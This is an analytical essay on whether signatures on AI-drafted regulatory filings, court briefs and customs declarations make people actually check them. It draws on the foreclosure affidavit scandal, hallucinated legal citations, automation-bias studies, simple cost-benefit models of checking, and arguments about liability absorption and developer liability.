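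Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after 2002 companies relied less on accounting estimates to make their profits look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An officer can truthfully certify accounts that reflect such decisions, so the shift is roughly what one would expect if the new rules made false figures riskier but left the pressure to meet profit targets in place.

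It's very difficult to attribute any of this to the signature. Within about two years, US companies also faced a new audit regulator, longer prison terms, stricter tests of internal controls and the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms. The certification rules soon applied to every company that filed reports with the SEC, so there were no similar uncertified companies for comparison. The SEC's June order covered only companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and in principle a researcher could compare companies just above and just below that cut-off. But by the end of August smaller companies had to certify too, so any comparison would cover only a few weeks.

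Counting corrections doesn't show whether signatories check what they sign either. The number of US companies that restated their accounts rose until 2006 and then fell. The rise could mean that accounts got worse, or that officers and auditors had started checking more carefully.

### Foreclosure affidavits at a minute each

The US foreclosure scandal of 2010 provides much more direct evidence, because the signers described under oath what they had done. In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to take back a home. It can often win without a trial by filing an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms the debt from personal knowledge of the lender's records.

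Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he did nothing else in a 168-hour working month, he had about one minute for each. He didn't read each affidavit in full or look at its exhibits, and he didn't sign in front of the notary, although the notary certified that he had. A Wells Fargo employee testified that she signed up to 500 documents a day and checked only that her own name and title were right. A vice-president at OneWest Bank who signed about 750 documents a week said she spent no more than 30 seconds on each.

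These affidavits had no knowledge qualifier to excuse the signers, who swore that they personally knew the facts. That was false whether or not the borrower owed the money. Federal bank regulators reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers had generally fallen seriously behind on their payments. A lender could file unchecked affidavits for years without anyone noticing, because they looked the same as checked ones and most of the debts were real.

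The practice came to light mainly because a few homeowners' lawyers questioned the signers. Exposure didn't always end it. A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC over similar affidavits in 2006, and Stephan had described his routine in a Florida case six months before his better-known testimony in Maine. Maine's highest court called his affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld a decision not to hold GMAC in contempt.

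The banks bore most of the consequences. Several suspended foreclosures in late 2010, and in February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of that was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances, and about $1.5 billion was cash for people who had lost their homes. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Stephan. The best-known conviction was that of Lorraine Brown, who had run DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents. She was sentenced to five years in prison for a scheme in which staff signed other people's names on more than a million documents.

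The affidavits were short and standardised, and the signers were fairly junior, so the comparison with a drug application is loose. But under any regime, the volume of sign-offs can be used to test whether signatories had time to check what they signed. Whatever care the declaration describes, a broker's employee who approves 500 AI-suggested tariff codes in an eight-hour day has an average of about 58 seconds for each.

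### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' briefs are more similar to AI-assisted filings. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments have a basis, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". As with the FDA's Class III device certification, the signatory vouches for having done some work.

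Citing an invented case is unusually good evidence that nobody checked the citation. A careful reader can miss a wrong figure, but a lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, usually within a minute or two. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who signed it had left the research to a colleague. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

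Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, has kept that database of court decisions since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter has 117 cases so far. At that pace it would end at about 200, although some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet.

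Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, fewer invented cases are reaching lawyers, and the decline doesn't show that lawyers are checking more. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so Charlotin's explanation may still hold for this autumn.

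The errors may also be changing. In February, a federal appeals court observed that they now often involve false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). To catch these, a lawyer has to read the cited case, not just confirm that it exists.

No one can calculate a rate from the database, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a software vendor's article, compares an earlier count of 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the 40 million include cases in which no one used AI, and that the 955 leave out errors no one caught. The undercount could be large. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material*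 (2025) points out that most US litigation takes place in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the main legal databases.

The total also overstates lawyers' part in the problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may have no legal training and no subscription to a legal database. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

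Whether AI was involved matters little to the question of checking. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer said no generative AI had written the section citing them and couldn't explain where they came from, but admitted she hadn't checked enough, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the citations had got there.

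Some lawyers thought the checking had already been done. Outside counsel for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight court filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* recounts that the lawyer who used the AI platform believed it was connected to the firm's legal database and checked citations itself. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

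Signatories who are caught don't necessarily start checking either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another Delaware case, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. The day after the other side complained, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, ethics opinions and training courses.

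Courts are also much better placed than regulators to expose such errors. A brief goes to an opponent who gains from finding a mistake, the cases it cites are public, and a judge who finds an invented one may write about it in a published decision. No opponent reviews a drug company's study report, and a wrong figure in it may come from a table that only the company and the FDA hold. Their correspondence about it is normally confidential. In customs, an invented product description may go unnoticed unless an officer inspects the goods or audits the importer. The absence of a list of 2,000 AI errors in regulatory filings would therefore be very weak evidence that such errors are rare.

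### People who review a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it doesn't depend on language models. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the field, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

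*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studies the task closest to checking a filing. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each worker saw ten figures and could compare them with the table. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether a worker who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

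Workers who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. Workers' attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. The participants weren't accountants and had little at stake, so a finance chief who could lose their career might behave differently. But the result about corrections could easily carry over to a company, where a reviewer who questions a figure often has to find the right one, tell the author and delay the filing.

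Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

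Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the whole drop came from the three patients with planted errors, the gap for those three would have been about 28 points. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

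Reviewers of written documents seem to have similar trouble. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements, which specify what a program must do, for signs of defects. Those who used ChatGPT accurately detected fewer signs but took about as long, so timing the reviews would not have revealed the difference. However, the participants were beginners, and they used ChatGPT to help check the requirements, not to write them.

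*For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical notes, cites more encouraging research, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition may be an easy case, since a misheard word often makes the sentence look odd, and omissions can be particularly difficult to spot, according to the same paper. Still, so large a fall shows that people can catch most of a machine's mistakes if the mistakes are common and visible.

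People don't always accept an AI draft as written, but how much they edit it doesn't show whether they checked it. In a 16-week study at a Dutch-speaking hospital, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages to patients and started from the AI draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those, they kept at most a tenth of its text (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*). But a clinician can rewrite every sentence for tone and still keep the wrong number of weeks. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that light editing may mean either that the model was accurate or that nobody looked closely.

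### When the model is usually right

A better model makes fewer errors, but each remaining error may be harder to catch. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared in a labelling task. In one of its studies, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Combining more people's judgements made this worse, because when most individuals miss a target, a majority vote misses it too. This is a problem for a company that responds to errors by adding reviewers, at least if they all check the document in the same way.

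The labellers weren't reviewing prose, and an accurate language model may get far fewer than 10% of its figures wrong. A filing can also end up with fewer errors even when the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If a draft contains 20 wrong figures and the reviewer catches 16, four get through, which is a fifth of the errors. If a better model makes only four mistakes and the reviewer catches one, three get through, which is three-quarters.

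In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time somebody will later lose to a missed error. In his main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error later takes up ten hours. The best checking time, in minutes, is then 5 × ln(*q* / 0.85%), where *q* is the share of drafts the reviewer expects to contain an error.

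If 10% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer knows it, they should spend about 12 minutes on each. If the model improves and only 2% are wrong, they should spend about four. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the reviewer spends less time checking when the model improves. A reviewer who trusts the model too much, believing that 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% are, will check each for less than a minute and let errors through in about 8.5% of drafts.

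Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs based on companies' SEC filings. Each brief contained nine figures. When the instructions gave the drafting model's true error rate, no wrong figure got through in the comparison he reports. When the instructions understated that rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was one model following explicit instructions about costs, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. But it suggests that a company that replaces human reviewers with a model would still face the problem of misplaced trust.

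Most human reviewers don't know their model's error rate on the documents they review, and they may get little feedback when they misjudge it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate AI-written content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. That gives some reason to hope that a personal signature helps, though Beck and colleagues' bonuses did not help.

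There is less recent evidence on time pressure and workload. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people who had less time to decide stuck more closely to an AI system's suggestion. But their own experiment didn't vary the deadline, and in the Pakistani trial both groups of doctors had the same 75 minutes. Neither the experiment nor the trial asked people to review hundreds of pages in the last week before a filing date, when signatories may be most short of time and most inclined to hope the draft is right.

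## When checking pays, and when the signature only absorbs liability

A signatory who leaves a draft unchecked may be making a sensible choice, given what they stand to lose. A simple model shows when. Take one statement in a draft, such as the number of patients who dropped out of a trial. Checking it is worthwhile for the signatory if

*c* < *e* × *h* × *p* × *L*

where:

- *c* is the cost of checking the statement;
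- *e* is the error rate, meaning the chance that the statement is wrong;
- *h* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one;
- *p* is the chance that the regulator later finds an error left in the filing;
- *L* is what the signatory loses if the regulator finds it.

The figures for this model are invented. Suppose a check takes two minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $2. The error rate is 1%, a check finds 80% of errors, the regulator finds 10% of those that remain, and each one it finds costs the signatory $5,000. The expected benefit of a check is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $4, which is more than its cost. Checking still misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.2% of statements stay wrong.

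Suppose the company switches to a better language model, with an error rate of 0.2%. The benefit of a check falls to $0.80, so the signatory stops checking. On a report with 2,000 statements, the company saves $4,000 and the regulator still receives about four errors.

A smaller improvement would leave the regulator worse off:

| Error rate in the draft | Benefit of a check | Does the signatory check? | Errors left in the filing |
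|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.00 | Yes | 0.2% |
| 0.6% | $2.40 | Yes | 0.12% |
| 0.4% | $1.60 | No | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | $0.80 | No | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | No | 0.1% |

Checking stops being worthwhile when the model's error rate falls below 0.5%. A model that is wrong 0.4% of the time therefore goes unchecked, and it puts twice as many errors into the filing as the much worse model did when its work was checked.

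The jump occurs because the signatory either checks a statement or doesn't, while the reviewer in Lijo's model can shorten the check gradually. But the AI reviewer in his experiment behaved more like the signatory in the table. It checked everything or nothing, and switched near the break-even point implied by the costs in its instructions.

Signatories also have to guess the error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, a company would have to check about 600 statements and find no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass that test only about three times in ten. It is safer to guess too high than too low. In Lijo's main example, a reviewer who thinks the model is ten times more accurate than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time somebody later spends on missed errors, compared with about seven minutes for a reviewer who thinks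 it is ten times less accurate.

### The gap between private and public benefit

Lijo's reviewer counts other people's losses, but a signatory might not. American courts often explain negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a person should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies it to people who oversee AI. The formula counts everyone's losses, whether or not a regulator finds out who caused them.

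Suppose each wrong statement costs patients or investors $5,000 on average. At an error rate of 0.2%, a $2 check is worth $8 to society but only $0.80 to the signatory, because the regulator finds only one error in ten.

A regulator could restore the $4 benefit by raising the penalty to $25,000, or by finding half of all errors instead of a tenth. Finding more errors may become easier as agencies use AI to compare filings with the data behind them. Raising penalties is less promising, since every fivefold improvement in the AI would require another fivefold increase, and few individuals could pay such penalties. People also may not respond to incentives as expected. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which a bonus for accuracy didn't raise the overall accuracy of people judging cases with or without AI help. Beck and colleagues found something similar.

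A company can get more from checking by working out which statements are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the average error rate is 0.2%, but a tenth of the statements, such as those that combine several tables, are wrong 1.1% of the time and the rest only 0.1%. Checking the risky tenth is worth $4.40 per statement, so the signatory would do it, and the filing's error rate would fall from 0.2% to about 0.11%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

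The chance of catching an error can also fall over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating entry-level work removes the training that produces future experts. If a company's new medical writers never build a summary from the tables themselves, they might catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. At a 1% error rate, a check would then be worth $2, no more than it costs.

### Excusing care and penalising its absence

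If the regulator excuses an error when the signatory has a record of checking the statement, a check also protects the signatory from liability for errors the check misses. Its benefit then rises from $4 to $5 at an error rate of 1%, and from $0.80 to $1 at 0.2%. The signatory would keep checking a slightly better model, down to an error rate of 0.4%, but the incentive to check still shrinks as the model improves.

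This rule has a more serious weakness if records are cheap. Ticking a box marked "verified" might cost ten cents, and if the regulator accepts the tick as proof of care, nobody has a reason to spend $2 on a real check. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) finds that the best liability rule for AI systems that act as doctors depends on what the medical record can prove, and that developers can design the record with their own future liability in mind. A company that designs its own review log can do the same.

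Alternatively, the regulator could penalise the failure to check, even when the regulator finds no error. If it examined 1% of statements and charged $300 for each of those that nobody had checked, the expected penalty for skipping a check would be $3, which exceeds the $2 cost of checking whatever the error rate. With the better model, checking would continue and 0.04% of statements would stay wrong, a fifth of the share under the original rule.

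In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a related result about people paid to correct AI output. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, it has to grow without limit as AI errors become rarer, or they will stop making an effort. No formula for such pay avoids this, and random spot checks of ordinary work don't solve the problem, because inspectors seldom find errors when there are few to find. Yin, Su and Li propose planting known errors and paying people for catching them, so that the reward for effort depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. Their proof assumes that workers know the AI's error rate and act only in their own financial interest.

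A permanent duty to check could eventually become wasteful. At an error rate of 0.001%, each error caught would cost $250,000. That might be worth paying to catch a wrong dose, but not a wrong count of the hospitals in a trial.

### What each regime does when nobody checks

The existing regimes differ most when a careful check misses an error, and when nobody checks but the document happens to be right.

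| | Careful check, error missed | No check, error found | No check, no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 356h | No crime; the FDA may still refuse the application | Seldom a crime unless the signatory suspected the error | The claim that data "have been reviewed" may be false |
| FDA manufacturing records | Probably no breach of the duty to review | Breach | Breach |
| SEC certifying officers | No false certification, but excess bonuses must go back | Doubtful conclusion about controls | Doubtful conclusion about controls |
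| US customs | Missing duty, but no penalty | Missing duty and a penalty for negligence | No penalty |
| British senior managers | Not liable | Liable if the firm broke a rule | Liable only if the weak checks themselves broke a rule |
| EU customs | Missing duty; any penalty depends on national law | Missing duty, perhaps with a higher penalty | No penalty |

The FDA's manufacturing rules come closest to penalizing a failure to check, as the Purolea letter showed. Proof of checking helps most directly under US customs law, because the importer has to disprove negligence. It also helps under the British test of reasonable steps, although there the regulator has to prove its case.

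EU customs law assigns responsibility for a declaration regardless of how much care went into it. Importers still have an incentive to check, since one who catches an error avoids the bill. As in the original model, that incentive shrinks as the AI improves.

Rules that base liability on what the signer knew are the weakest in this respect, and can even make checking risky. An official who finds a wrong figure, fails to get it corrected and signs anyway has lied to the FDA, while one who never looked has usually only been careless. For an official with no reason to suspect the figure, most of *L* comes from the risk of losing a job or a reputation, not from the penalties printed on the form.

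### Indemnities and insurance

An employer may indemnify a signatory by promising to pay any penalty and legal costs. Suppose it covers 90% of the $5,000. The signatory would then lose only $500, so a check at the 1% error rate is worth $0.40 to them, and they have no financial reason to do it. But the employer would bear the other $4,500, so the same check is worth $3.60 to the employer, which can order it and pay for the time.

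An indemnity can therefore help by moving the incentive to the employer, which controls the schedule, but it makes things worse if the employer can't tell whether its staff really check. An indemnity also can't cover every penalty. The SEC's 2022 rule on recovering bonuses forbids companies from reimbursing executives for what they have to repay, and the FCA doesn't let firms pay the fines it imposes on their employees. An employer also can't serve an employee's prison sentence or restore a lost licence.

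If an insurer covers the employer as well, neither the employer nor the signatory has much reason to pay for checks, unless the insurer inspects them or charges more when they are poor. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, makes a similar point about firms that sell AI output with a promise that people can step in when it fails. Clients can't see whether those people are capable, but a firm's promise to pay for failures can serve as evidence that they are. If an insurer covers that promise without monitoring the firm, clients learn nothing from it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy. His model uses assumed values, so its numbers are little guide to real markets.

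He also discusses the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. He worries that a firm without cover can't make a believable promise to pay. In the simple model, losing cover also helps, because the company bears its own losses again and has more reason to check. The effect on filings is probably small either way, because the best-known exclusions are for general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage.

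### The pay of people hired to sign

Some signatories are outsiders who sign for a fee, such as the US agent of a foreign drug company or a customs broker who acts as importer of record. If a company pays such a signatory a bonus for every correct statement, a check that costs $2 is worthwhile to the signatory only if the bonus is at least $250 per statement when 1% of the draft is wrong, $1,250 when 0.2% is wrong, and $12,500 when 0.02% is wrong. No company would pay that, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that companies in this position may instead delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

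A flat fee creates a different problem because a company that chooses the cheapest signer will tend to get someone who has little to lose and doesn't check. A signer who could lose $5,000 for each error the regulator finds would have to charge at least $3 per statement to cover $2 for the check and $1 for the errors it misses. A signer who has only $500 to lose and doesn't check has an expected loss of $0.50 per statement, so they can charge much less.

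Better AI may also attract such people. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models peer review at academic journals. Once AI can write a passable review, less conscientious reviewers who used to decline start to accept and let the AI do the work. The editor has more reviewers, but their average effort falls. Hired signatories might respond in the same way, although reviewers usually aren't paid and risk less than signatories do.

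Licences work against both problems, because a broker with a licence to lose has more at stake than a single fee.

### The liability absorption argument

Critics of human sign-off suspect that its main purpose is often to provide someone to blame. Liability absorption is the use of a signature to place blame on a person who couldn't check the document, or whom nobody expected to. The argument that AI-assisted filings work this way has three premises and a conclusion:

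1. The signatory can't check documents at the volume required.
2. The employer controls the time and tools for checking.
3. Blame falls on the signatory anyway.
4. So the signature mainly protects other people.

The idea owes much to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which argues that people who supervise automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas these people protect the technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, early news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

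*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about public agencies. Green examined 41 policies and found that most research contradicts their assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm. He argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, while agencies and vendors shift responsibility to junior staff. In medicine, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) argues that doctors who approve AI recommendations may absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip. Lawton, who lists himself in the declaration of interests as "a potential liability sink", is a clinician and heads AI at a hospital trust.

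None of these works is about regulatory filings, so each premise needs testing there.

#### Can the signatory check?

Checking 2,000 statements at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, so an official who receives the report the afternoon before the deadline can't do it. But the company can have the report checked for $4,000, which is trivial next to the cost of a clinical trial. For a large filing, the premise therefore usually holds for the person who signs but not for the company.

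Continuous work is different. A broker's employee who had to approve 500 tariff codes a day would need almost 17 hours to spend two minutes on each. The employer could hire two more people or accept fewer shipments, but the employee can do neither. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "fictional human oversight", because the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement.

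#### Who controls the time and tools?

A signer's control over the staff and time available for checking depends largely on rank. A chief executive and finance chief have considerable control because they decide how many accountants the company employs and when drafts are due. A regulatory official who joins the project at the end probably has much less.

Tools can matter as much as time. If the drafting software linked every figure to its source table, and this cut a check from two minutes to 20 seconds, the cost of a check would fall to about $0.33. Checking would then pay until the error rate dropped below about 0.08%, compared with 0.5% in the original example. An employer that buys software without such links makes it irrational for the signatory to check at error rates between those two thresholds, perhaps without realising it.

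The software's designers have some control too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the supervisor who approves the last step can be liable for an error when the designer of the component that caused it is not. A party that can reduce the harm but has nothing to lose from it is likely to invest too little in prevention.

#### Does the signatory get the blame?

Elish's evidence is about public perceptions in news coverage and official reports, and she doesn't claim to have studied legal liability. But one of her examples ended in a criminal conviction. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was switched off. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in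 2023.

But Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame, not the technicians who operated it. She suggests this was partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the software. Most errors in filings emerge in a similar way, through an inspection or audit that can take months, so investigators have time to look for causes beyond the person who signed.

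The law on filings also differs from the law on medical negligence. Lawton and colleagues explain that an injured patient in England usually finds it easiest to sue over the clinician's mistake. The hospital normally pays, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. A claim against the software developer would be harder and more expensive to prove, and the developer's contract may prevent the clinician from recovering anything from the developer.

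A regulator can usually act directly against the company without first blaming an employee. Customs can penalise the importer, the FDA can refuse the application, and a European authority can suspend a medicine. In the foreclosure scandal, too, the banks bore most of the consequences. The idea that the signer absorbs the liability is more accurate for people whose own licence is at stake, such as lawyers, customs brokers and Qualified Persons.

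#### Whom does the signature protect?

The signature seldom protects the company from its regulator. Under US federal criminal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work partly for the company's benefit. A signatory who lies on Form 356h therefore adds to the company's liability.

Senior managers are more likely to benefit. When a plant manager sub-certifies that the figures from one factory are sound, the finance chief can more credibly claim to have believed them. If the plant manager had one afternoon to approve 300 AI-written explanations, the finance chief still gets that protection but learns nothing useful about the figures.

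Vendors can also benefit. According to KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), the warnings in medical AI companies' terms of service amount to a list of checks that the doctor has agreed to carry out. For example, a warning that "output may contain errors" makes the customer responsible for finding those errors.

### The case for personal exposure

Personal liability can also give a signatory bargaining power. The company needs the signature by a certain date, and the signatory can first ask for the source tables, a second reader or two more days. If each day's delay would cost the company $50,000, it can easily justify spending $4,000 on checking to get the signature on time. A manager will also find it much harder to dismiss "I could lose my licence" than "I would feel more comfortable with another look". On this view, reducing the signatory's liability would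 remove their best reason for insisting on more checking.

The signatory has this power only if they are hard to replace. A drug company that can't persuade one official to sign Form 356h may be able to find another, or use its US agent. A listed company can't do this, because its finance chief has to sign in person, and investors would notice a replacement a week before the annual report. A manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine in the EU unless a Qualified Person certifies it. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age*, an overview of US laws on human review, asks whether workers have the right to override or reject an AI recommendation, and the equivalent question for a signatory is what happened to the last person who refused to sign.

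A named person also makes enforcement easier. Thirty people and a language model may have contributed to a study report, and each person can truthfully say that somebody else was responsible for the wrong figure. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The signature gives an investigator one person who must explain how the company checked the report. It also lets the state impose penalties that a company can't treat as a business expense. Shareholders pay a company's fine, but the finance chief can personally lose a licence or go to prison.

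Defenders of personal liability can add that it rarely replaces the company's liability. A company that pays for the error anyway has its own reason to give the signatory time to check the filing, and it won't save much money by blaming the signatory. Lawton and colleagues would answer that money isn't the only loss. A finding of fault can end a career even when the employer pays, and they warn that clinicians who feel responsible for harming a patient can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress.

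The argument that a signature only absorbs liability fails for chief executives and finance chiefs, who control the conditions under which they sign and can refuse. It holds for a clerk with a quota of 500 codes a day if the clerk is punished for errors that nobody could have caught at that speed. The drug company official falls between them, and whether the argument holds there depends on how early the company hands over the draft and whether it would accept a refusal.

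### When liability should fall on the AI developer

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model the choice between holding the user of an AI system liable and holding its developer liable. In their model, an expert such as a doctor or engineer gets a recommendation from the system and decides whether to take a risky action that could harm someone else. The recommendation may be a hallucination. The expert can pay to check it, but the check catches only some hallucinations.

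If the expert is liable, they have the right incentives to check and to avoid unjustified risks. But the developer has no reason to make the system more accurate, because customers can't see how much it has invested and won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests more, but the expert may check too little, although experts who care strongly about their reputation sometimes check too much.

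The paper concludes that user liability can be desirable only if it makes users check. If a signatory would approve the draft unread anyway, holding them liable achieves nothing and leaves the developer no reason to improve its model.

They also find that better technology can backfire, because users may stop checking when it would still be worthwhile, as the signatory did at an error rate of 0.4%. Better checking can also weaken a liable developer's incentive to invest, because the developer pays only for the errors that users miss. If users catch 80% of them, that incentive falls to a fifth of what it would be if nobody checked.

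The model fits a small customs broker better than a large drug company. A drug company can test a drafting tool before buying it and negotiate a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors, so the tool's accuracy isn't hidden in the same way. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that AI companies should pay for physical harm regardless of fault, partly because consumers have little incentive to avoid risky products. That reasoning doesn't easily apply to a company whose own filing is at stake.

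Vendors sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI tools generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and also commit the vendor to improving its product, since it will have to pay if it doesn't. A vendor that covered penalties for wrong figures in a filing would have a similar incentive, but its customers would have less reason to check.

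De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which liability shifts from the user to the developer if the user checked the output. This gives both of them a reason to prevent errors, and it further weakens the case for holding users liable whether or not they checked. But it can be hard for courts to apply, because they would have to determine whether a user had checked the draft or only signed it.

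## Ways to make a signature show that checking took place

A regulator that wants to treat checked documents differently from unchecked ones cannot tell them apart by their signatures. Auditors, courts and researchers have tried or proposed several remedies. Some change who signs or what the signer certifies, while others test whether reviewers find errors.

### Naming the individual

The best evidence on naming the person responsible comes from auditing. Audit reports used to carry only the audit firm's name, although one person, the engagement partner, led the work. For financial years ending in April 2009 or later, British law required partners to sign in their own names. The partners certified nothing new about the accounts, but supporters of such rules expect people to take more care when outsiders can link them to the result.

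*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before the signature requirement with the first year after it. Abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that can inflate reported profits, fell significantly. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, and auditors expressed reservations about the accounts more often, but audit fees rose. Comparisons with matched companies in the United States and other European countries generally showed the same improvement.

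The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered a similar signature in 2009. Audit firms objected that it would expose partners to lawsuits and raise costs without improving audits. As a compromise, since 31 January 2017 firms have named the partner in a separate Form AP, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name.

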